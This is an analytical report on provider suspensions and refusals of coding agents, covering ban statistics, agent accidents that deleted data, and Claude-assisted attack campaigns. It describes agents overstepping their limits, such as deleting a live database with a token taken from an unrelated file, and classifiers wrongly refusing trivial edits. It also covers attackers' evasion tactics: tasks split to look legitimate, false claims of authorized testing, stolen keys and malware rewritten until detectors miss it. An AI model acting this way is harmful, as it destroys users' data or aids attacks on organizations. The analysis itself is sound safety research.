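In February 2026, Google restricted the accounts of many subscribers to Antigravity, its AI coding product. They had used their Antigravity login to send model calls from OpenClaw and similar third-party harnesses. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, called this "malicious usage" that had badly degraded the service for others. He also accepted that some users hadn't known it broke the terms. Google's stated motive was server load, and it didn't accuse the agents of doing anything dangerous on their users' machines.

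Users found that the restriction went beyond Antigravity, although Mohan said that only Antigravity access was affected. In Khoshbahar's forum thread, *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, one person quotes a support reply explaining that it also covered Gemini CLI (Google's own command-line agent) and anything else that used the same private API. Another had connected a third-party agent, OpenCode, for a single day and then got the same error in both OpenCode and Gemini CLI. *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity* reports that the Gemini web app still worked for one affected user.

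Some people reported losing their entire Google account. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes one user's screenshot of an email about such a loss. The email cited a policy violation without mentioning OpenClaw, so the connection is possible but unproven.

The support reply also described a zero-tolerance policy under which Google could not reverse the suspension. On February 27, Google reversed all the restrictions it had imposed on people for using third-party tools. The rule stayed in force, and Google now tells people who want to use another company's agent to pay for an API key.

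Anthropic had dealt with much the same problem more narrowly. On January 9, it began rejecting subscription logins from harnesses other than Claude Code, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* (2026). This broke thousands of developers' workflows overnight, also without notice, but they could see from the error message that the same login still worked in Claude Code. A provider can therefore end one kind of use for all its customers without suspending any of them.

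### How far each stop reaches

A classifier refusal usually stops one conversation, while a suspension stops every session on the account. If one session triggers a suspension, the user also loses unrelated sessions, such as one fixing a typo on a second laptop. An organization-wide suspension also stops the sessions of colleagues who were not involved.

Even so, a customer's different ways of reaching the model don't always fail together:

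| What the provider blocked | What stopped | What still worked |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation, through a classifier | That conversation | Other sessions on the account |
| Subscription logins in other harnesses (Anthropic, January 2026) | OpenCode and similar tools | Claude Code with the same login |
| Antigravity access (Google, February 2026) | Antigravity, Gemini CLI and third-party agents on the same login | The Gemini web app, in at least one case |
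| A company's Team plan (Anthropic, April 2026) | About 110 employees' Claude accounts, including the administrators' | The company's API keys |

Claude Code can use either a subscription login or an API key, and an approved key in the environment takes precedence over the login. At the agricultural company, a session running on an API key would presumably have continued while a colleague's session on the Team plan failed. But an API key can fail too, since Anthropic lists a disabled organization as one cause of the error that rejects a saved login or an API key. Anthropic can also put an organization on hold while a member's own account stays in good standing.

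Customers can also buy access to Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, in which case Claude Code signs in with the cloud provider's credentials. Suspending a Claude subscription wouldn't by itself invalidate an Amazon login, but it is unknown whether Anthropic has the reseller cut off the same customer. One commenter on the agricultural company's thread pushes for using Bedrock at work, arguing that a company banned by Amazon would have bigger problems than losing Claude. The commenter reports no case that shows whether a ban carries over.

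### Work left half-finished

None of these users reports that a suspension left a live system broken. It could easily happen, though, when a job takes several model calls and the states in between are worse than either end. Suppose an agent is renaming a column in the database behind a website, with a separate model call for each step:

| Last step completed before the stop | What the stop leaves behind |
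|---|---|
| Take the website offline | The website is down and nothing else has changed |
| Copy the data into a new column | The website is down, with the data in both columns |
| Install code that uses the new column | The website is ready but still down |
| Put the website back online | The website works, with an unused column left over |
| Delete the old column | The job is finished |

If the agent is stopped after any of the first three steps, the website stays down until a person notices. An agent that leaves the website running avoids this but risks losing data, which is harder to spot. After the copy, customers' new entries go only into the old column, so if someone finishes the job the next day without copying again, the website loses a day of entries.

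Skipped cleanup can also create a security problem. An agent may open a firewall port to run a test, or put a password in a temporary file, and plan to undo this at the end. If the provider suspends the account before then, the port stays open and the password stays in the file.

Refusing a model call doesn't interrupt a local command that is already running, so the agent could avoid most half-finished states by putting all five steps into one script. Database transactions similarly apply a group of changes completely or not at all. But a single script gives the provider only one chance to intervene, for the reasons given in the section on timing. Working in small steps makes the agent easier to stop, but also makes it more likely to be stopped with the task half-finished.

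The harm from a half-finished state depends on how long it lasts. OpenAI's June incident was resolved in under three hours, and Belo's suspension lasted 15 hours. One Google user waited three weeks before support replied that it couldn't reverse the suspension. A user at the keyboard can finish the job by hand or with another provider's model. The situation is worse when an agent is running unattended at night, because nobody is there to take over.

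A billing problem has similarly interrupted Cursor customers' agents. *Unpaid invoice alert blocks all agents every auto rebill*, by greenham13, describes a team that spent up to $10,000 a day and that Cursor charged after every $1,000. Each time, the system briefly treated the new invoice as unpaid and stopped all the team's running agents. The block lasted about ten seconds, but a person had to resume the agents afterward, five to ten times a day. Cursor called this undesirable and later reported a fix.

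If an agent needs a person to restart it, a mistaken suspension at 2 a.m. can stop its work until morning, even if the provider lifts it within ten seconds. The complaint came from one team, which reported disruption but no broken systems. This is weak evidence that most stops at arbitrary moments only waste time, since that team's agents may not have been doing anything that a sudden stop could damage.

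### A warning or a last call

A provider could reduce these risks by warning users before suspending them. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company warns users when it believes their prompts break its usage policy. For API customers, the warnings depend on thresholds across the whole account, so one program that breaks the policy can trigger a warning for a company whose other programs are fine. Daniel, the agricultural company and the Google users all say they got no warning.

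When a provider suspends an account over identity documents, billing or the customer's choice of harness, it could usually give an hour's notice with little downside, because the agent isn't doing more harm with each step. Google's case is a partial exception, since every extra hour added to the load on its servers.

If the provider suspects deliberate harm, warning the user before suspending the account gives them time to do more of it. Someone stealing customer records could use an hour's notice to copy the rest of them or move the session to another account.

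Allowing one last call for cleanup carries a similar but smaller risk, because it adds one call to the lag in the earlier arithmetic. With a 30% chance of detection at each call, the extra call raises the chance that an agent completes a two-call harm from 70% to 100%, but a ten-call harm only from 4.0% to 5.8%. These figures assume one tool call per completion. Without a limit on tool calls, a malicious user could have the model pack a dozen commands into the last completion.

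One call may also be too few for honest cleanup, since restarting a database and confirming that it works usually takes at least two. If the provider stopped the agent because it was deleting the wrong files, letting it clean up means trusting the same judgment that caused the problem. A check before execution could restrict the agent to steps such as restarting a service it had stopped, but only if the harness is unmodified.

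A safer compromise might be a last completion that contains only text. The model would list the services it had stopped, the access it had opened and the steps that remained. Because the provider produces the completion, it can withhold any tool calls, whatever harness the user has. A malicious user could still type in commands from the list by hand, so a classifier would have to review the text, but otherwise the list would add little to the transcript already on the user's disk. The list would help an honest user recover more quickly, but it wouldn't bring the website back online during the night.

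Users banned by Anthropic can usually still log in to export their data, though the type of violation may restrict what they get. The export preserves records of past conversations but doesn't help with a job in progress.

### Mistaken refusals of ordinary requests

Classifiers also block single requests by mistake. In April 2026, a Cursor user complained in the forum thread *Claude opus 4.7* (2026) that Anthropic's usage policy was blocking trivial edits, such as changing a setting from true to false or writing "Hello, world!" The forum already had a thread about the same error, so other users had probably encountered it too.

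The requests look harmless and the refusals were very likely mistakes, but the complaint doesn't establish what triggered them. A harness sends much more than the user's latest sentence, so the classifier may have reacted to a file in the project, Cursor's own instructions or something earlier in the conversation. Anthropic could probably find out from the request number the user included.

The billing rules mentioned earlier offer some indication of how often the classifiers are wrong. Anthropic charges for refusals before any output only in the three categories where it measures "low volumes of false positives": biology, building competing AI models, and extracting the model's reasoning. It charges for these to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Refusals before any output in the cyber category are free.

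Anthropic has a financial interest in charging for cyber refusals, so its decision not to is fairly believable evidence that too many of them block legitimate work. That matters for coding agents, which often handle passwords, network tools and security fixes. But the billing rules don't provide an error rate. A category can have a low volume of false positives simply because few people send requests of that kind, and free billing doesn't prove that most cyber refusals are wrong. Anthropic charges for refusals partway through a response in every category, so those charges aren't evidence about accuracy.

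The previous section mentioned that auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. That figure is for a classifier that reviews tool calls on behalf of the user. The safeguards that refuse requests are separate, so the figure can't be used as their rate of mistaken blocks.

### Appeals and the rate of error

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the number of suspensions for the first half of 2026, and the previous edition gives the earlier figures. The percentages are calculated from these counts.

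| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become better at correcting them. The bans and appeals counted in each period also don't match exactly, because Anthropic can decide an appeal months after the ban.

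The share of wrong bans depends on how many of the 96.5% of banned users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned. If none were, and Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, 0.37% of the bans in early 2026 were wrong. If they were wrongly banned as often as the users who appealed, 10.6% of the bans were wrong, or about 1.2 million accounts. The low figure is probably closer if most banned accounts were throwaways whose owners, such as spammers and criminals, open new ones instead of appealing. But an innocent user may also switch to a competitor instead of appealing.

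An unsuccessful appeal doesn't prove that the ban was right. In the OpenAI forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (2026), a reply to a suspended user suggests that OpenAI may have processed the appeal before rolling out its fix for a mass suspension. *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal* describes a Google appeal form with a box to tick and no space to dispute the finding. An innocent person could regain access through such a form only by going along with the accusation.

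Restoring an account doesn't prove that suspending it was a mistake. When Google restored accounts in February, it kept the rule their users had broken, so this was mostly leniency. OpenAI's apology for an incorrect deactivation is much clearer evidence of error.

Public complaints are a poor guide to how often suspensions are right, because wrongly suspended users are much more likely to complain than rightly suspended ones. Suppose a provider suspends 1,000 accounts, 10 of them wrongly. If half of the wrongly suspended users complain in public and only one of the other 990 does, five of the six complaints are justified, even though 99% of the suspensions were correct. Readers also can't check the complaints. *Appeal Request* (2026) reports that its author, whom Google banned in June, had used only Google's official program, but only Google has the records to confirm or refute that.

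To measure the error rate, independent reviewers would need to examine a random sample of suspensions and the conversations and account records behind them. To measure the harm to work in progress, they would also need to know which accounts had an agent running when they were suspended. Anthropic's totals cover all its products and don't separate those accounts from idle ones.

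## Which real harms a refusal would have stopped

In most of the published accidents, a coding agent destroyed data with a single command, so refusing its next model call would have saved little or nothing. The published attacks lasted days or weeks, so a refusal could have prevented much more harm, but the provider usually acted after the attackers had stolen data.

To compare the cases, readers need to know how many model calls the harm took, when the provider could first have noticed it, when the provider acted, and what a refusal at the next call would have prevented. Few published accounts cover all four, so readers have to infer the rest from what the agent did.

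### PocketOS: a database gone in nine seconds

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the founder's account.

The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single deletion request.

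PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, but the volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds.

Crane doesn't mention which machine the agent ran on, but the data was on Railway's servers, so shutting down the agent's computer a moment later wouldn't have restored it.

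The agent needed one model call to delete the database. It probably needed at least one earlier call to find the token, and would then have sent the token's text to the provider in the same request that produced the deletion command. With a fast classifier, the provider could have saved the database by refusing that request, or by withholding the response once the model had written the command. A refusal one call later would have come after the deletion.

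A classifier would have had trouble detecting grounds for refusal, though, because coding agents often read files that contain keys, and deleting a test volume can be reasonable. The warning sign was the combination of a token from an unrelated file and a deletion nobody had asked for.

The model calls continued after the deletion. Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, and it replied with a list of the safety rules it had broken.

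A delay at Railway would have protected PocketOS better than a refusal. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions through its API took effect at once. Railway has since given the API the same 48-hour window. If the API had had it earlier, nobody would have needed to catch the agent within seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, by April 27. Before then, Crane's customers spent Saturday handing over cars without records of who had booked them.

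### Deletions on users' own machines

The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* (2026), a post on a small security blog, describes a worse loss. On July 19, 2026, Claude Code was clearing a cache for The Mythic Society, an organization in Bengaluru, India, that documents ancient inscriptions. Claude Code was working in Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux on a Windows computer.

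The agent's command was supposed to pass the name of each cache folder to a second shell as `$1`. Because of a quoting mistake, the first shell replaced `$1` with nothing before the second one started, so the command to empty a cache folder became `rm -rf /*`, which tries to delete every file on the system. The deletion spread from Linux to the Windows drives and ran in the background for four minutes.

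The agent noticed the deletion and tried to stop it, first by killing the process and then by shutting down Linux, but Claude Code's safety classifier blocked both attempts. Udaya Kumar, who ran the project, ended the deletion by shutting Linux down by hand. The society lost about 15% of its archive, including the only photographs of some sites.

The blog relies on Kumar's own report, which contains one error. The command can't have gained administrator rights as it spread, because `rm` has only the rights of the account that runs it. But WSL usually lets any Linux account change the Windows user's files, which would explain the damage just as well. The blocked rescue also fits Willison's report that auto mode sometimes blocked an agent from stopping harmful code.

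Refusing the next call would have been useless here and could have been harmful, because the agent needed completions to notice the deletion and try to stop it. If the classifier had allowed the agent's first attempt, the model calls after the mistake would have saved part of the archive.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, a Reddit user asked the agent for a backup in August 2026. With a single command, the agent deleted what it took to be a misplaced copy of the backup, but the path, written in Unix style, was the user's own Windows profile folder. The model's next completion was an apology, "Sorry, typo." Refusing that completion would not have prevented the deletion, because the command had already run.

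Claude Code normally asks before it deletes a home directory with `rm`. The user doesn't explain why that protection failed, but the unusual form of the path is one possible reason.

*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reports that Claude Code deleted a developer's 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* gives the time as 103 seconds and calls the deletion alleged. That is about 466 files a second, far too fast for a separate tool call per file, so the agent must have used one command or a few. At *TraceLab*'s average pace of a model call every 28 seconds, an agent would make about four calls in that time. A quick refusal could have saved some files if the agent deleted them in several batches, but it would have saved none if the agent used a single command.

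Slow deletions are no easier for the provider to stop. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on Google's developer forum about a lost web application, Saw_Moe quotes the agent's explanation that a folder-deletion command had been running for more than 16 minutes and had removed the source code. An agent's explanation of its own mistake isn't strong evidence, since a model can produce a plausible story from the conversation. If the explanation is right, the harness or the user had a quarter of an hour to kill the command, but refusing model calls would have left it running.

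In other cases the agent worked locally but did its damage elsewhere. According to a victim's account in the AI Incident Database, Claude Code wiped the online infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, a course platform, during a move to Amazon's cloud. The platform held two and a half years of students' work. The automatic snapshots disappeared too, as PocketOS's backups had. A backup that the agent can't reach protects against accidents like these better than a faster refusal would.

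Unlike an agent on a user's machine, the Replit agent that deleted a customer's database in July 2025 ran on Replit's own servers. Replit could have stopped the server as well as the model calls, but only after noticing that something was wrong.

### Extortion and espionage with Claude Code

An attacker who breaks into a series of organizations gives the provider many more chances to refuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money to keep it private. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organizations in one month, including hospitals, government bodies and emergency services. Claude Code ran on the attacker's own Linux system, where it searched for weak points, broke into networks, sorted the stolen data and wrote ransom notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000.

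Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of activity. It doesn't say when the campaign started or when it first noticed it, so the time to detection is unknown. But given the number of victims, the ban clearly came late for many of them.

If the attacker hit the 17 organizations at an even pace, about one every two days, a refusal that held from the end of the first week would have spared about 13 of them. The ban couldn't recover data the attacker had already copied, and the attacker didn't need a language model to publish stolen files or wait for payment.

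The attacker's standing instructions in the CLAUDE.md file also falsely presented the work as authorized security testing, which involves many of the same steps. A provider that refused at the first network scan would also have refused many honest testers. It could be more confident that the work was criminal once the agent began drafting extortion demands, but by then the attacker had already stolen the data.

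Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives better dates. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims. The group had targeted roughly 30 organizations and broken into a handful.

Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work. The operators had divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and told Claude that they worked for security companies doing defensive tests. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually led to their detection.

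The published examples also suggest how much time a provider has to act. Finding and exploiting a weakness took Claude one to four hours, with two to ten minutes of human work. Extracting and sorting a database took another two to six hours. If the provider had detected the attack during the first phase and refused all further calls, it could have prevented the second, possibly even if the decision took an hour.

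An hour is still a long time for this operation, which carried out several actions per second at its peak. Even at two per second, it could carry out 3,600 actions in half an hour, while an ordinary coding agent at *TraceLab*'s pace would make about 64 model calls. The attackers paused for human approval before exploiting a weakness and before choosing which data to take, which gave the provider a little more time.

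The bans ended this group's use of the accounts that Anthropic found, but they may not have ended the espionage. Anthropic has evidence that the group handed over its access to the victims' systems to other teams, which could then continue without Claude. It was up to the victims to close that access, so notifying them may have prevented more harm than the bans did.

### Attacks that ran on stolen keys

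By 2026, attackers were avoiding bans by using other people's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of them, the attackers stole API keys from Anthropic's customers and used the keys to run their agents.

One group of cases involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. An attacker used one stolen key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and continued an attack on a nonprofit. In another operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours.

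The individual breaches were quick. One attacker went from a stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. At *TraceLab*'s pace, one agent would make about 390 model calls in that time, and several agents in parallel would make more. The provider would therefore have had very little wait before the next call it could refuse, and even an hour of human review would have left time to interrupt the breach. Connecting the activity to an attacker was the hard part.

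Stolen keys make that harder because the traffic appears under a real customer's name. A French-speaking activist, working alone, ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. The attacker's software switched between keys and mixed its requests with the key owners' own. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker broke into at least 14. If those breaches were evenly spread over the month, cutting off all the keys after a week would have prevented about ten of them.

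Cutting off one key wouldn't have been enough. Another attacker's agents switched automatically to a victim's keys when they found them, and the same operation went on to attack about 30 AI companies in four days. To stop such an agent, the provider has to recognize its activity across accounts, not just suspend the one that triggered the alarm. It also has to revoke the stolen keys, which may stop the rightful owners' products from working until they install new ones. Unlike the users in the previous section who lost access by mistake, these owners will usually want the provider to do this.

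Anthropic banned accounts, notified authorities and worked with victims, but it couldn't take back what the attackers had published. The activist had already built a search engine for the stolen records and put it on the dark web, where it could run without further help from Claude.

### What a ban leaves running

Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that depended on the model to keep its malicious software undetected. The operators had agents monitor whether security products were detecting the software. When a product did, the agents rewrote the software and tested it again until the product no longer detected it.

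If Anthropic had refused the agents' calls, the rewriting would have stopped. Software already installed on victims' computers would have kept running until defenders found it, but the operators would have had to repair it themselves or connect another model. Defenders' discoveries would therefore have stayed useful for longer, which matters in a campaign aimed at more than 20 organizations.

The operation also had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen logins and copied victims' files without human involvement. A ban would stop only the jobs that call the model, as with scheduled jobs on a user's own computer.

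The same reasoning applies to malicious programs that call a hosted model while running on a victim's machine. Revoking the key should disable any function that needs a new response from the model. It won't disable functions written into the program itself, and it may achieve little if the attacker has included spare keys or a connection to another provider. A criminal who wants a program to keep working for months has good reason to include both, or to use an open model that no provider can switch off.

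### Moving to another model

A ban prevents less if the attacker can switch to someone else's model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks between September and November 2026. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the attackers combine automated hacking tools with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. A user can run an open model on rented or private machines, where no company reviews the requests.

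Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that even older models such as the Chinese DeepSeek worked well enough for many of the attackers he tracks. If the model refuses, they start a new session and try again. Johnson also describes an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which the attacker gave the agent only rudimentary instructions, and it found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

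Attackers can also easily prepare to move a campaign to another model. A Chinese-speaking group described in Anthropic's September report saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions. Anthropic can ban the group's accounts, but if those files are on the group's own machines, the group can use them to continue with another model.

Attackers work hard to keep access to the stronger models, which suggests that refusal isn't futile. One group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Others buy and sell stolen keys. But a stolen key also saves money and hides the user's identity, so this trade doesn't prove that Claude is much better for their purposes. One gang sold "Claude" access that secretly led to a different model, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the customers noticed.

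Direct comparisons suggest that open models trail the leading companies' models in cyber ability, but that the gap is shrinking. According to Lawfare, an independent evaluation found that the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting weaknesses. Kimi came out about two months after Opus 4.5. By July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that open models were approaching the leading models.

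A small difference at each step can still add up. Suppose an attack has ten steps that must all succeed. A strong model that completes each step 95% of the time would finish the attack about 60% of the time, while a weaker one that completes each step 85% of the time would finish it about 20% of the time. These rates are invented, but they show how an attacker forced to switch to the weaker model could succeed only a third as often.

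The attacker can make up for this by trying more often. If attempts are independent, the weaker model needs about four to match one by the strong model. Extra attempts cost little, which is why Loui's attackers can afford to start over. But extra attempts also create more activity for the victim to detect. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC considers current tools noisy and easy to detect, but warns that later ones may be quieter.

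A refusal therefore probably hinders a capable attacker more by forcing them onto a weaker model than by delaying them. Reconnecting a harness to another model can take minutes, but the weaker model fails more often for the rest of the campaign. Those failures may be enough to defeat an attack on a well-patched target, though they may make no difference against neglected systems, which the NCSC mostly sees attackers exploiting.

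None of this applies to accidents, since the user has no wish to continue them.

### What case reports leave out

A refusal that works early leaves little to report. If a classifier had refused the request that led to the deletion at PocketOS, Crane would have seen an annoying error message and written no post. Nobody can count the deletions prevented this way, so published accidents make refusal look less effective than it is.

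The companies' threat reports have the opposite bias. Each company chooses its cases and describes its own response. Anthropic describes all its 2026 cases as "disrupted", although some attackers had already stolen data from dozens of organizations. It also warns that it selected the most notable operations. Accounts that lasted only minutes are unlikely to be included, so the lengths of these campaigns aren't a fair estimate of how long misuse usually lasts.

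Anthropic also has records only of how its own models are used, so it can't easily tell whether a banned attacker gave up or continued elsewhere. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

In an influence operation in the Central African Republic, an operator asked Claude to name real people as militants, apparently to turn the security forces on them. Anthropic reports that Claude refused. The operator then switched to claims from anonymous sources. The refusal seems to have kept the names out of that text, which may have mattered a great deal to those people, but the operation continued until Anthropic removed the account.

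Every entry in the last column of the table below is a judgment, because nobody can rerun the incidents with an earlier refusal. The judgments about attacks assume that the refusal covers all of the attacker's accounts and that the attacker doesn't switch to another model. A dagger (†) marks an inference.

| Case, and where the agent ran | Model calls the harm took | When the provider could first have noticed | When the provider acted | What a refusal at the next call would have prevented |
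|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026; Cursor, machine not stated | One to delete the volume, probably at least one before it to find the token† | When the agent looked for a token† | No refusal before or just after the deletion† | The whole loss if the search had triggered it; nothing after the deletion† |
| Mythic Society, July 2026; user's computer | One | When the model wrote the faulty command† | During the deletion, when the classifier blocked the agent's attempts to stop it | Nothing; it could have prevented a rescue† |
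| Windows profile folder, August 2026; user's computer | One for the deletion | When the model wrote the path† | No intervention reported | Nothing† |
| 48,000 files, September 2026; developer's computer† | One or a few† | At the first deletion command† | Unknown | Some files at most† |
| Web application in Antigravity; user's computer† | One, by the agent's account | When the model wrote the command† | Google replied on its forum after the loss | Nothing† |
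| Data extortion, reported August 2025; attacker's computer | Many† | During the first break-in† | After potentially 17 or more victims in a month | Most later break-ins, but not demands over data already stolen† |
| State-linked espionage, September 2025; attackers' systems† | Thousands of requests at peak | During the first hours of searching for weaknesses† | Over ten days from mid-September | Later thefts, but not use of access already handed to others† |
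| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026; attackers' systems† | Many† | When unusual activity began on a stolen key† | Date not published; one key stayed in use for about three weeks | Most attacks made with that key, if prompt† |
| Activist campaign, spring 2026; attacker's systems† | Many† | When similar activity appeared on several customers' keys† | Date not published; the campaign lasted a month | About ten of 14 known break-ins, if it came after a week† |
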